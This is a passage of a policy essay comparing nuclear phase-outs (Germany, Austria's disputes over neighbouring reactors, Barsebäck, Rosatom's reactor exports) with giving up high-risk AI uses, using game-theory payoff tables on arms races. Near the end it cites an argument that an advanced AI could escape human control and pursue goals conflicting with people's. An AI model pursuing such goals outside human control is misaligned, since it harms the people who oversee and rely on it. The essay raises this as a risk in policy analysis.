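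The German case suggests judging a decision to give up any dangerous technology by comparing the harm the technology would have caused with the harm its substitute will cause, in the same place and over the same years. Past performance does not reliably predict either. Germany's air became cleaner after 2011, but it would have been cleaner still if the reactors had kept running.

Suppose an army gives up software that identifies intruders around a base and fires on them. It may post sentries instead, but tired sentries also shoot the wrong people. Or it may install a simpler device that fires at anything warm that moves and cannot tell a farmer from a soldier. The ban could save lives if well-rested sentries took over, but would probably lead to more deaths if the heat sensor did. If the army counts only the mistakes its software would have made, the ban will look like a gain either way.

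## Is a country without reactors still exposed to its neighbours' reactors?

Austria has never run a nuclear power station, yet the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 contaminated it more heavily than almost any other country outside the Soviet Union. The 1978 referendum applied only to Austria, and five of its eight neighbours still run reactors. Austrian governments have tried to change this through bargaining, environmental reviews and lawsuits, with modest results.

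### The fallout of 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, about 1,000 kilometres from Austria. The wind carried the radioactive cloud first to Scandinavia and then to central Europe. According to the national weather service, GeoSphere Austria, it began to rain in western Austria just as the cloud arrived. Several districts had 20 to 25 millimetres of rain in a day, which washed radioactive caesium onto the ground, while the east of the country stayed almost dry.

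Caesium-137 on Austrian soil averaged 21 kilobecquerels per square metre and peaked at 185 (Mraz, 2021, *Results from the flexRISK project and reflections on emergency preparedness*). One kilobecquerel is a thousand radioactive decays a second. In the Soviet Union, people living where levels exceeded 185 kilobecquerels per square metre had a right to resettlement. Levels above 200 occurred only in Ukraine, Belarus, Russia and parts of Scandinavia, according to Plantosar's *Strahlen*, part of an environmental report by the province of Styria.

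Even so, the average dose in Austria was small. *Fallout and Exposure of the Population in Austria after the Chernobyl Accident* puts it at 0.55 millisieverts in the first year, whereas people typically receive two or three a year from natural sources. About three-quarters of the dose came from food, and Austria could reduce that part by restricting the feeding of fresh grass to livestock, banning the sale of fresh vegetables and having dairies select the least contaminated milk. Together, these measures cut the expected dose by about 30%.

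### What an accident next door could do

Several plants are much closer to Austria than Chernobyl is. In the Czech Republic, Dukovany is little more than 30 kilometres from the Austrian border and Temelín is about 50. In Slovakia, Bohunice is about 55 kilometres away and Mochovce about 100. Slovenia's only plant, Krško, is about 80 kilometres south of the border.

In the *flexRISK* project, funded by Austria's Climate and Energy Fund, Seibert, Arnold and colleagues (2013) estimated the effects of a severe accident at each nuclear plant in and around Europe. They chose one accident with a large release for each reactor and simulated how the release would have spread in 2,788 real weather situations. For every place on the map, they calculated the share of those situations in which the contamination or dose passed a given threshold, then multiplied it by the accident's estimated yearly frequency.

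Austria gives children iodine tablets if it expects a thyroid dose of 10 millisieverts within a week. The tablets fill the thyroid with ordinary iodine so it cannot take up the radioactive kind. Accidents at neighbouring plants could cause doses in Austria above the country's intervention levels in 5% to 25% of the weather situations. In one simulated accident at Krško, with the weather of 18 January 1995, some adults in Austria would receive nearly 600 millisieverts to the thyroid. Above 500 millisieverts, Austria recommends tablets even for people over 40.

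The study ranks Czech plants as the largest source of risk to Austria, followed by Slovak and Hungarian ones. The ranking depends heavily on the estimated accident frequencies, which range from about one large release in 42,000 years for some Soviet-designed reactors to one in a billion years for the best German ones. For a reactor of the worst type, with unfavourable weather 25% of the time, the chance of doses in Austria reaching the intervention level would be about one in 170,000 a year. Seibert and colleagues doubted these frequencies. The large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima occurred within roughly 10,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which suggests that the official estimates are too optimistic. When they tested a smaller difference in accident frequency between the best and worst reactors, the Soviet designs no longer dominated the risk.

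The estimates of how far fallout travels are more reliable, because they do not depend on how often accidents happen. *Assessment of possible consequences from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* (Seibert, Arnold and colleagues, 2015) concludes that an accident could require protective measures 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, though the worst effects would usually fall within 100 to 300 kilometres. A neighbour's decision to close a plant therefore matters to Austria. The 2013 report describes the German reactor Isar 1, which closed after Fukushima, as having been a major source of risk for Austria. By giving up Zwentendorf, a plant of the same design about 40 kilometres from Vienna, Austria removed one of many sources of risk.

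Austria can also prepare for accidents it cannot prevent. Mraz reports that schools and kindergartens throughout the country keep iodine tablets and that anyone can get them from a pharmacy. Germany distributes tablets in advance only within about 10 kilometres of a plant, and Switzerland within 50.

### Bargaining over Temelín

Austria had its strongest leverage while its neighbours were applying to join the European Union, because every member had to agree to each stage of the negotiations. When the first reactor at the Czech Temelín plant started in October 2000, Austrian protesters blockaded border crossings and their government threatened to hold up the Czech application. Chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel and the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, met at Melk Abbey that December, with the EU's enlargement commissioner as mediator. Their agreement gave Austria a hotline for reporting incidents,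 expert talks on safety and an environmental assessment of the plant. A follow-up agreement in November 2001 listed seven safety issues for the Czechs to resolve.

In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition, organised by the far-right Freedom Party, calling on Austria to veto Czech membership of the EU unless Temelín closed. The government, in which the Freedom Party was the junior partner, did not use the veto. The Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004 with both Temelín reactors running, and Austria lost its leverage. The two countries attached a declaration to the accession treaty promising to honour their agreement, but Austrian politicians continued to complain that the Czech government had not dealt properly with some of the seven issues, such as the protection of high-pressure steam pipes. The Czech Republic has since ordered two more reactors for Dukovany.

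As a condition of EU membership, Slovakia closed the two oldest reactors at Bohunice in 2006 and 2008. The EU had judged them impossible to bring up to an acceptable standard at reasonable cost. It made no such judgement about the Czech plant at Temelín, so Austria would have had to block the Czech application on its own, sacrificing an enlargement that it also wanted.

### A right to ask questions

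Two international conventions give a country some say over reactors next door. Under one of them, the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government that plans a project likely to cause significant harm across a border, such as a nuclear plant, must notify the countries that may be affected. It must also send them its environmental assessment, let their citizens comment, consult their governments and take due account of the results in its decision. It can still approve the project over their objections. The convention sets no safety standard, and its compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

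In 2010 Ukraine extended the lives of the two oldest reactors at its Rivne plant without consulting its neighbours under the convention. In 2014 the convention's members found that Ukraine had broken the rules, and it later opened an assessment. According to the Environment Agency Austria, Ukraine notified Austria, answered Austrian experts' questions in writing in April 2021 and received their final recommendations. By then the reactors had been running on their extended licences for about ten years. Austria obtained information it would not otherwise have had, and perhaps some improvements, but the review came too late to influence the original decision.

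The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 in response to Chernobyl, covers the plants themselves. Its members must have a regulator that is separate from the promoters of nuclear power, assess their plants' safety and prepare for emergencies. They must also consult neighbours whom a proposed plant is likely to affect, and give them enough information to judge the risk themselves. A country that cannot make an existing plant safe enough should close it as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding the timing. Members review one another's reports every three years. There are no international inspectors or penalties, and the convention only asks members who disagree to consult each other. EU members must also follow the EU's nuclear safety directives, which the European Commission can enforce in court, but these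 do not allow one country to close another's plant.

### Going to court

The province of Upper Austria, which owned an agricultural school about 60 kilometres from Temelín, tried to stop the plant by suing its operator in an Austrian court under the law on nuisance between neighbours. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Austrian court could not order changes at Temelín. Austrian law protected officially authorised plants in Austria from such orders but not those abroad, and the EU court found this discriminatory.

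Austria's national government challenged state aid instead, since new reactors rarely get built without it, starting with Hinkley Point C in England. Britain had promised the plant a stable price for its electricity, a guarantee on its bonds, and compensation for its investors if a future government closed it early for political reasons. The compensation makes it more expensive for Britain to give up the plant later. Austria argued, among other things, that building a nuclear plant was not an objective of common interest and that the aid breached environmental principles. It lost in 2018 and again on appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (2020). The judges held that such aid does not need to serve a common interest, and that each member state may choose its own energy sources,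 including nuclear power. They also held that the Commission cannot approve aid for a nuclear activity that breaks EU environmental rules, which was a minor win for Austria.

Austria won its second case, against aid for Paks II, a pair of Russian-designed reactors in Hungary. Russia had agreed to lend up to €10 billion for them, and Hungary was to add €2.5 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision to approve aid* (2025) explains that Hungary had given the construction contract to a Russian company without a public tender. A tender could have changed the cost and therefore the size of the subsidy, so the Commission should have checked whether skipping one was legal. The judges annulled its approval for this reason, which was unrelated to the danger to Austria. Only Luxembourg supported Austria in either case, while France,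 Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary were among its opponents.

The victory did not stop the project. The Commission opened a new investigation of the aid and said the ruling did not prohibit construction, according to Interfax's *EC investigating possibility of state aid for Hungary's Paks 2* (2026). Hungary poured the first concrete in February 2026, five months after the judgment.

Paks II may still fail, mainly for reasons other than the judgment. Hungary's new government is reviewing the project and considering whether to replace the Russian contractor because of delays, rising costs and dependence on Moscow (Digges, 2026, *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence*). Until the review ends, the government will not say whether construction should continue (Gazda, 2026, *Átfogó átvilágítás Pakson*). The judgment adds to the uncertainty, but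 Hungary could hold a tender and choose another builder, and Austria would still have new reactors next door.

### Buying electricity from the same reactors

Austria's rivers carry less water in winter, so its hydropower stations produce less just as demand rises. The country then imports electricity, much of it from Germany and the Czech Republic, and some of this comes from reactors. Since 2015 Austrian suppliers have had to match everything they sell with certificates of origin, and they use none from nuclear plants. But companies trade these certificates separately from the electricity, so a supplier can buy Czech power and pair it with a certificate from a Norwegian dam. The customer's bill then shows no nuclear power, while the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín runs as before. These imports weaken Austria's case against Temelín when it argues with the Czech government, though the plant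 would probably run almost as much without Austrian customers.

### Why Barsebäck closed

Denmark had more success with Sweden. Sweden's Barsebäck plant, on the coast about 20 kilometres from the centre of Copenhagen, had two reactors, which started up in 1975 and 1977. Denmark decided in 1985 to do without nuclear power. Danish protesters marched against Barsebäck for years, and Danish governments repeatedly asked Sweden to close it. The first reactor shut in November 1999 and the second in May 2005.

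Denmark had no legal power to close Barsebäck, but Sweden had already decided to give up nuclear power and needed to choose where to start. Sweden's phase-out law told ministers to consider a reactor's location as well as its age, design and importance to the electricity supply. Barsebäck, near Copenhagen and equally near the Swedish city of Malmö, was an obvious first choice. The Swedish state also compensated the owner, which had fought the closure in court and lost. Danish pressure therefore probably explains why Barsebäck closed first better than why Sweden closed reactors at all. The closure made Copenhagen safer, but owners of the remaining Swedish reactors later raised their output, which made up for much of the lost nuclear power.

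Czech governments, by contrast, wanted more nuclear power, and Austria was asking them to write off a plant they had just finished. Persuasion seems to work best when the neighbour already has reasons to stop.

### Which AI harms cross borders?

Some harms from AI stay almost entirely where the system is used. If police in London arrest the wrong person because of a false face match, the harm happens in London, and British law can punish the mistake and prevent the next one. The same is true when a city's software wrongly stops a resident's welfare payments. A country that gives up these uses protects its own population from most of these harms, whatever its neighbours do.

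A country that bans its own autonomous weapons, by contrast, still faces those of its enemies. An automated cyberattack can shut down a hospital's computers from another continent, and attackers can send the same program to thousands of targets at once. A government that tracks its critics with AI mostly harms people at home, but it can also use phones and social media accounts to follow critics who have fled abroad.

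A country that gives up high-risk AI is in a worse position than Austria in two ways. First, nuclear accidents are unintended and the wind determines where the fallout goes, but an attacker chooses its target and may prefer a country that has given up its defences. Austria's decision to give up nuclear power did not make the Czech plant at Temelín more dangerous to Austrians, but giving up a weapon could make an attack more likely. Second, AI is easier to hide than a reactor. Danes could see Sweden's Barsebäck plant across the water, and Austria knew which plants to ask about, but an army can add target-selection software to an ordinary drone without its neighbours noticing. A duty to notify neighbours, like the one in the Espoo Convention, would therefore be much harder to check.

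## Who builds reactors abroad now that Western firms build few?

Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, builds most of the reactors that countries order from abroad, including the one at Paks in Hungary that Austria challenged in court. American firms led this trade for much of the Cold War, and supporters of nuclear power often say that the West then withdrew and Russia took its place. If the West withdrew by choice, and if Rosatom's reactors are more dangerous than Western ones would have been, restraint moved the risk abroad and increased it. Neither point is obvious, and a firm can also lose orders because its reactors cost too much.

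### How large is Rosatom's share?

Chinese or Russian firms designed 94% of the reactors whose construction started in the past decade, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That figure includes the reactors that China and Russia build at home, so it is not a share of exports. Construction began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia.

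Rosatom claims nearly 90% of the reactor export market. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports*, from the Warsaw think tank OSW, contrasts this claim with Rosatom's agreements for 22 reactors in seven countries at the end of 2025, when 60 to 70 were under construction worldwide. But the worldwide total includes reactors built by domestic suppliers, so the comparison doesn't refute the claim. By a rough count, other foreign suppliers are building only three large reactors, two French ones at Hinkley Point in England and a Chinese one in Pakistan. If Rosatom is building 20 abroad, its share is about 87%.

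Counts of Rosatom's foreign reactors differ mainly because they define construction differently. OSW counted signed agreements. *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted at least 20 units under active construction in seven countries in February 2026. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report* also gave 20, for July 2025, but it included a Russian-designed reactor in Slovakia and left out Hungary, where concrete pouring had not begun. In August 2026, Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, claimed 28 units in nine countries, according to Interfax's *Rosatom in talks with 15 countries on building NPP units* (2026). His figure includes small and medium reactors as well as large ones. Aris (2026), in *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more*, lists Uzbekistan and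 Belarus as the two extra countries.

The Bellona Foundation, a Norwegian environmental group critical of Rosatom, also puts the figure at 20 for April 2026 in *Rosatom 2025* (Nikitin and Gorchakov 2026). The unit numbers below are from the World Nuclear Association, with Hungary in place of Slovakia.

| Country | Units | Who finances construction |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | China |
| India | 4 | Russian loans for about 85% of two units and 50% of the others |
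| Turkey | 4 | Rosatom, which will own the plant |
| Egypt | 4 | Mostly a Russian loan |
| Bangladesh | 2 | Russian loan for 90% |
| Iran | 1 | Iran, which at one point fell behind on its payments |
| Hungary | 1 | Russian loan for up to 80% |

### What do buyers owe Rosatom?

Rosatom can offer design, construction, fuel, staff training and maintenance in one package, and the Russian state often lends most of the money at low interest. Western suppliers usually have to assemble a consortium and ask the host country to share the cost. A government that cannot raise $12 billion may choose a supplier more for the loan than for the reactor.

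Russia's Rosatom is building four 1,200-megawatt reactors at Akkuyu in Turkey. Under its build-own-operate model, a Rosatom subsidiary finances, owns and runs the plant, and plans to recover the cost, now about $25 billion, by selling the electricity. Rosatom may sell up to 49% of the plant, but an attempt in 2018 failed and it was looking for investors again in 2025. Turkey avoids the debt and much of the construction risk, but Russia will control a plant that could supply a tenth of Turkey's electricity. OSW notes that Rosatom has already replaced a Turkish construction contractor with a Russian one. Rosatom would like to make this model its standard offer, but so far only Turkey has accepted it.

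A buyer that borrows also finds it hard to change suppliers. Hungary had spent more than €2 billion on the new Paks reactors by the time work on the first began, including about €1.1 billion paid to Rosatom. Bellona's Dmitry Gorchakov told Digges that changing the contractor could delay the plant by another five to ten years. Hungary's four existing reactors also run on Russian fuel.

Siddi and Silvan observe that studies of the nuclear trade tend to borrow the idea of dependence from oil and gas, but the idea fits nuclear fuel only loosely. A gas supplier can cut off a customer overnight, while a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its operator can store more. After the invasion of Ukraine, EU countries with Russian-designed reactors stored more fuel, and they paid Russia about 70% more for fuel in 2022–2025 than in the four years before. All of them have also signed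 contracts with other suppliers, and Finland has already loaded American fuel. Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe from 2021 but has not withheld nuclear fuel.

### Why do Western firms win so few orders?

American and French firms had trouble building reactors at a predictable price. The EPR, a design that France's Framatome and Germany's Siemens developed together in the 1990s, ran years late and far over budget at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France. CSIS reports that these failures strengthened Rosatom's reputation as a reliable supplier. No national ban kept American or French firms out of the export market. Neither country has given up nuclear power, and both governments promote reactor exports.

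Western countries also ordered few reactors for themselves. The concrete poured at Paks in February 2026 was the first for any new reactor in the EU since work began on Hinkley Point's second unit in December 2019, when Britain was still a member, according to World Nuclear News' *Work programme being planned for next year, as Paks II audit continues* (2026). Firms without orders lose experienced engineers, welders and suppliers, which makes the next plant slower and more expensive to build. Ashley Finan, a nuclear researcher at Columbia University, told The Signal (2025) that China and Russia benefit from experienced workforces, lasting supply chains and generous state finance, which keep their projects on schedule and on budget. That overstates Rosatom's record, since Akkuyu's first reactor slipped from 2023 to 2026.

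Weak demand was partly political. Italy and Germany ordered no reactors after deciding to give up nuclear power, so their firms had no new plants at home to keep up their skills. A national exit can weaken an export industry in this indirect way. The effect probably mattered more than any rule about exports, but nobody can cleanly separate it from the effects of high costs, cheap gas and slow growth in electricity use, which would also have discouraged orders.

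Russia also had its own reasons to sell reactors. Miller and Volpe (2023), in *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, argue that Russia came under more pressure to compete for influence through reactor sales once the United States was the only superpower, and that its autocratic government shielded the industry from opposition at home. If they are right, Russia would have pursued the same customers even if Western competitors had been stronger, though it might have won fewer of them.

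### Siemens quit, and Rosatom lost a partner

Siemens is the best example of a firm that left for political reasons. It built Germany's reactors and exported others to Switzerland, Spain, the Netherlands and Argentina. In 2001 it merged its reactor business with Framatome's in a joint venture, later called Areva, and kept a 34% stake. In 2009 it decided to leave the venture, partly because of disputes over who should pay for the overruns at Olkiluoto, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Post Fukushima, Germany and Italy lead retreat from nuclear energy*. Within a week its chief executive, Peter Löscher, met Vladimir Putin to discuss a large partnership with Rosatom.

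Löscher cancelled that partnership in September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident and a few months after Germany decided to close its reactors. He said that Siemens would no longer build or finance nuclear plants. *Renouncing nuclear* (Borrud, 2011) reports that he attributed the decision to the accident and to "the clear positioning of German society and politics". Siemens also had commercial reasons to leave. *Siemens quits the nuclear game* (World Nuclear News) reports that little had come of the Russian plan, that Siemens had been shrinking its nuclear business for years, and that its settlement with Areva included a four-year non-compete clause.

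Even if politics drove Siemens out of nuclear power, its exit did not leave its customers to a Russian rival, because it had already handed its reactor business to a French company and was planning to work with Rosatom. Without Germany's phase-out, Siemens might have supplied turbines and control systems for Rosatom's exports and made them more attractive. Rosatom therefore lost a partner, at least for a few years, and it is hard to name a reactor order that moved from Germany to Russia as a result.

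### Is Rosatom less careful?

Rosatom's current export reactor, the VVER-1200, belongs to the same generation as the newest Western designs and has little in common with the type that exploded at Chernobyl. China chose to buy it even though it can build its own reactors. The design alone is no reason to call Rosatom less careful than Western firms.

Construction quality is a better reason for concern. In July 2026, engineers testing the first reactor at Rooppur in Bangladesh found that two of the three pressure relief valves in its primary cooling circuit did not work properly. A valve that did the same job had jammed open at Three Mile Island. Repeated tests failed to solve the problem, and Rosatom took parts meant for the second reactor, according to *Rosatom advances nuclear projects abroad* (Digges, 2026). The tests caught the fault before the reactor started. That October, China connected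 a reactor of the same type to its grid after less than five and a half years, a record for the design. Gorchakov attributes much of the difference to the customer, because Chinese firms handle most of the construction, supply and management themselves, while Bangladesh relies on Rosatom for far more.

The country where a reactor stands has to license and inspect it whoever the seller is, so safety oversight depends on the buyer too. Hungary has an experienced regulator. After part of the soil reinforcement collapsed at the Paks site in January 2025, work could not resume until the regulator allowed it in June. Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt, by contrast, are building their first nuclear power stations. NucNet's *State-led economies are more likely to overlook regulation and governance* reports a think tank's warning that sellers like Russia and China pay too little attention to regulation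 in the countries they sell to. A Western seller might have insisted on stronger regulation, or might not have sold to these countries at all. Turkey's inspectors may also one day have to close a plant owned by the Russian state, which sells Turkey much of its gas.

The evidence on whether the new sellers are less careful about the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed. Russia requires Iran to send back the spent fuel from its Bushehr plant, so that Iran cannot extract plutonium from it. Western sellers have been careless in the past. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States has since become stricter. China fits the description of a less careful seller better than Russia does. It sells reactors to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association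 of exporting countries that includes China, bar such sales, but China defends them by pointing to an agreement made before it joined. Thew (2023), in *Negating Non-proliferation*, raises a similar concern about China's dealings with Argentina.

Rosatom's conduct in Ukraine is the strongest evidence against it. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022, and Rosatom has helped to run it since. Digges (2026) reports in *Rosatom faces pressure abroad as Zaporizhzhia’s nuclear risks deepen* that the plant has repeatedly come under attack and lost its outside power supply, and that it has had difficulty obtaining diesel. Even a shut-down reactor needs power for cooling, and diesel generators are the backup. Rosatom's role there shows what it will do when the Russian government requires it, which ought to worry a country that lets Rosatom own its plant, but it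 doesn't show that a Rosatom reactor in Egypt is more likely to melt down than a French-built one would be.

### Sanctions and new competitors

The EU and the United States have largely avoided direct sanctions on Rosatom because their own reactors use Russian fuel and enriched uranium, but sanctions on banks have still hurt it. In 2024 the US Justice Department froze $2 billion meant for the Akkuyu plant in Turkey, and in July 2025 workers there protested over months of unpaid wages. Turkey has since arranged to pay for Russian gas by sending money straight to the company building the plant. Rosatom's foreign revenue fell from $18 billion in 2024 to $17.2 billion in 2025, the first decline since 2016.

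Further measures are coming slowly. A US law of September 2026 delays sanctions on Rosatom's executives until January 2028. The European Commission has proposed measures against about 60 more Russian banks, cryptocurrency platforms and payment services, but all 27 EU governments must agree. In a company statement that Kommersant published as *Алексей Лихачев указал на риски санкций ЕС для кооперации по АЭС «Пакш-2»* (2026), Likhachev said that such restrictions mainly harm European firms, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

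Rosatom now has to compete harder for new orders. Finland cancelled a Russian reactor in 2022, South Korea won the Czech order for two reactors at Dukovany, and Poland chose the American firm Westinghouse for its first plant. Strict conditions don't always push buyers to Russia. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium and bought four South Korean reactors. But some of Rosatom's lost business is going to China. Ghana chose a Chinese company for its large plant in 2025 and American firms for small reactors. Kazakhstan picked Rosatom for its first plant and China for the next two, over French and South Korean bidders.

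OSW says Rosatom has not signed a binding contract for a new foreign project in five years. CSIS counts one, signed with Uzbekistan in 2024, and construction there formally began in June 2026. Most of the reactors Rosatom is building now come from agreements made about a decade ago or earlier.

### How much of the trade leaked?

Most of Rosatom's 20 reactors are not cases of leakage, because they did not result from anyone else giving up the trade. China could have built its own. Hungary awarded its contract without a tender, so Western firms could not bid. Turkey held a tender in 2008 that was open to Western firms, but only a Russian-led group made an offer. Egypt and Bangladesh needed loans of a size that Western suppliers rarely offer.

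Iran and India come closer to being cases where a rival took work that Western countries refused. Siemens's reactor subsidiary began the Bushehr plant in Iran in the 1970s and stopped work after the 1979 revolution. The United States later pressed Western suppliers not to return, and Russia finished the first reactor. Most exporters refused to sell reactors to India after its 1974 nuclear test, but the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to build there. The exporters lifted their restrictions in 2008, yet American and French firms have still not started a reactor in India, so the restrictions are not the whole explanation. Iran and India have five of the 20 units. In both countries, Western governments held back mainly because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons, not because of their views on nuclear power at home.

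Nobody knows how many reactors Western firms would have sold otherwise. If the number is small, as seems likely given their costs, few orders could have shifted to other suppliers. Orders also shift slowly, since buyers take years to choose a supplier and a decade or more to get a reactor.

Leakage is much easier to see in the supply of reactor parts. Siemens had kept selling equipment that nuclear plants use, and in 2019 it and Framatome won a contract for control systems at Paks. The German government did not grant an export licence, and Rosatom ended Siemens's role at the end of 2025. Rosatom said Siemens's share was less than 4% of the plant's equipment and that Russian or European products could replace it. At Akkuyu, Germany's long review of an export permit for electrical components led Rosatom to buy them from China instead, so that order seems to have leaked completely. Germany delayed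 the plant but did not stop it, because another firm could make the same parts.

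## Why does competition make an AI use harder to give up than a reactor?

When Siemens lost its part in the Paks reactors, other suppliers stood to gain the work, but countries don't compete this way when they generate electricity. A reactor in Slovakia powers as many Slovak homes whether or not Austria has one, so its benefit to Slovakia is absolute. A benefit is relative when it depends on what a rival has. A drone that reacts in half a second is worth a lot against an enemy whose drones need two seconds, and much less once the enemy has bought the same model. Some commercial benefits are relative too. A bank that uses AI to approve loans in a minute takes customers from slower banks until they buy similar software.

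### Three payoff tables

Three tables show how much this matters. In each, one country chooses a row, another chooses a column, and the entry is the first country's payoff. The other country faces the same choice from its side. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Reactors | Neighbour gives up | Neighbour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Country gives up | 3 | 3 |
| Country keeps | 2 | 2 |

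Giving up reactors scores one point higher in both columns, so the country can decide without knowing what its neighbour will do. If the country valued nuclear power more, the scores in the two rows would be swapped, and it still wouldn't need to know its neighbour's choice. A neighbour's reactor brings a risk of fallout, but that lowers both scores in the right-hand column by about the same amount, so the choice stays the same.

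| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival gives up | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Country gives up | 3 | 0 |
| Country keeps | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by keeping the technology, whatever its rival does. If the rival gives it up, a country gets 4 points by keeping it and 3 by giving it up. If the rival keeps it, the country gets 2 points by keeping it and 0 by giving it up. Both countries therefore keep it and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both gave it up. Promises don't help, because a country that trusts its rival completely still does better by cheating. A penalty would help if inspectors could catch a cheat. If other governments then imposed sanctions worth two points, a country that kept the technology alone would get only 2 points, less than the 3 from complying.

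| Assurance game | Rival gives up | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Country gives up | 4 | 0 |
| Country keeps | 3 | 2 |

In the assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a country is worse off as the only one with the technology than if both give it up, perhaps because the technology endangers its owner. Once both have given it up or both have kept it, neither gains by switching alone. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

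Trust is enough in the assurance game because a country that is sure its rival will give up the use wants to give it up too. It doesn't need to be certain. If *q* is the chance that the rival gives up the use, giving it up is worth 4*q* and keeping it is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so giving it up is better when *q* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping it is better whatever the value of *q*.

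The difference matters most to a country that is thinking of stopping first. In an assurance game, a rival that sees the country has really stopped does best to stop too, because stopping gives it a payoff of 4 and keeping the technology gives it 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best to keep the technology, which gives it 4.

Countries can find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when it is repeated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one cheats, and then neither ever holds back again. With the numbers above, a country that cheats gains one point in the first year and loses one point in every later year. It gains nothing overall if it values next year's payoff at least half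 as much as this year's. But the threat works only if the other country notices the cheating soon and can catch up, which depends on the technology.

Some high-risk AI uses don't involve a rival. Live facial recognition in London leads to the same number of arrests whether or not the police in Paris use it, so the reactor table applies here too. A government could stop its own police from using it without other governments' cooperation.

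### What outsiders can see, and what they can copy

A country can see whether its neighbour has closed a reactor, but not whether its neighbour's drones carry target-selection software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that AI firms give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others can verify promises to slow down. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. But an army is much less likely to let a rival's inspectors study its targeting software.

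Developing the most advanced AI is easier to observe than using it. The blog Continuations argues that the next stage of development needs so much new computing capacity that even a rough agreement would delay it significantly. Data centres that large are hard to hide, but a small program running on a drone doesn't need them.

Reactors are slow to bring back, as Italy has found. An army that kept a copy of its target-selection software could restore it with an update, though after a long break it would also need trained crews and current data on enemy vehicles. A country risks less by giving up the software first if it can resume within weeks, but its promise also gives its rival less assurance.

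Which effect is stronger depends on how soon each side would notice cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each speed up, pause or resume AI development at any time. When new capabilities stay hidden until a firm releases them, a longer delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Being able to resume quickly therefore makes restraint safer if rivals can see each other's work, but more fragile if they cannot.

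Copying a reactor takes a specialised supplier, billions of dollars and often a decade. An AI model is a file, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download and run. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American firms and officials worry that such models from China are catching up with American ones. Once a model is public, rivals can keep using it even if one country stops.

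Copying can also help a country that holds back. The newsletter post *America First* speculates that if foreign developers rely heavily on what American firms make public, the United States could slow everyone down by slowing itself. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models. If the share is high, acting alone would be far more effective than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

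A power reactor produces essentially one thing, electricity, so a country that closes one knows what it is losing. A country that gives up image-recognition software also loses harmless uses, such as finding earthquake survivors. If it gives up only the military use, its rival has to trust it to keep its word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues face this problem in their proposal for an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave current, safe applications alone. Verification is central to the proposal because the two governments do not trust each other.

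Defensive uses create a similar difficulty. Abraham and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that countries seeking only security can still threaten each other, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Software that shoots down incoming drones may differ little from software that attacks a convoy.

### Is AI an arms race?

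The argument about rivalry has mostly concerned the development of advanced AI, not particular uses. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that this is not a classic arms race, in which two countries can spend heavily on weapons without either getting ahead, yet either would lose by stopping. One country could at least in theory win such a race. With advanced AI, Grace wrote, the winner may be the AI itself, if its goals conflict with people's and it can pursue them without human control. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

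Companies and governments are plainly racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can act against their own interest. In her example, cities compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The payoff tables support her, because both countries keeping the technology is a stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and in the assurance game. We therefore cannot infer from the race which game they are in.

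Abraham and colleagues model the disagreement with two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks. Each country can proceed carefully or hurry. The one that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one hurries, the careful one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either hurries, both lose *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that hurries alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*, compared with both being careful.

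Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and *x* is 25%. A country that hurries alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, and in an assurance game if it is 3.

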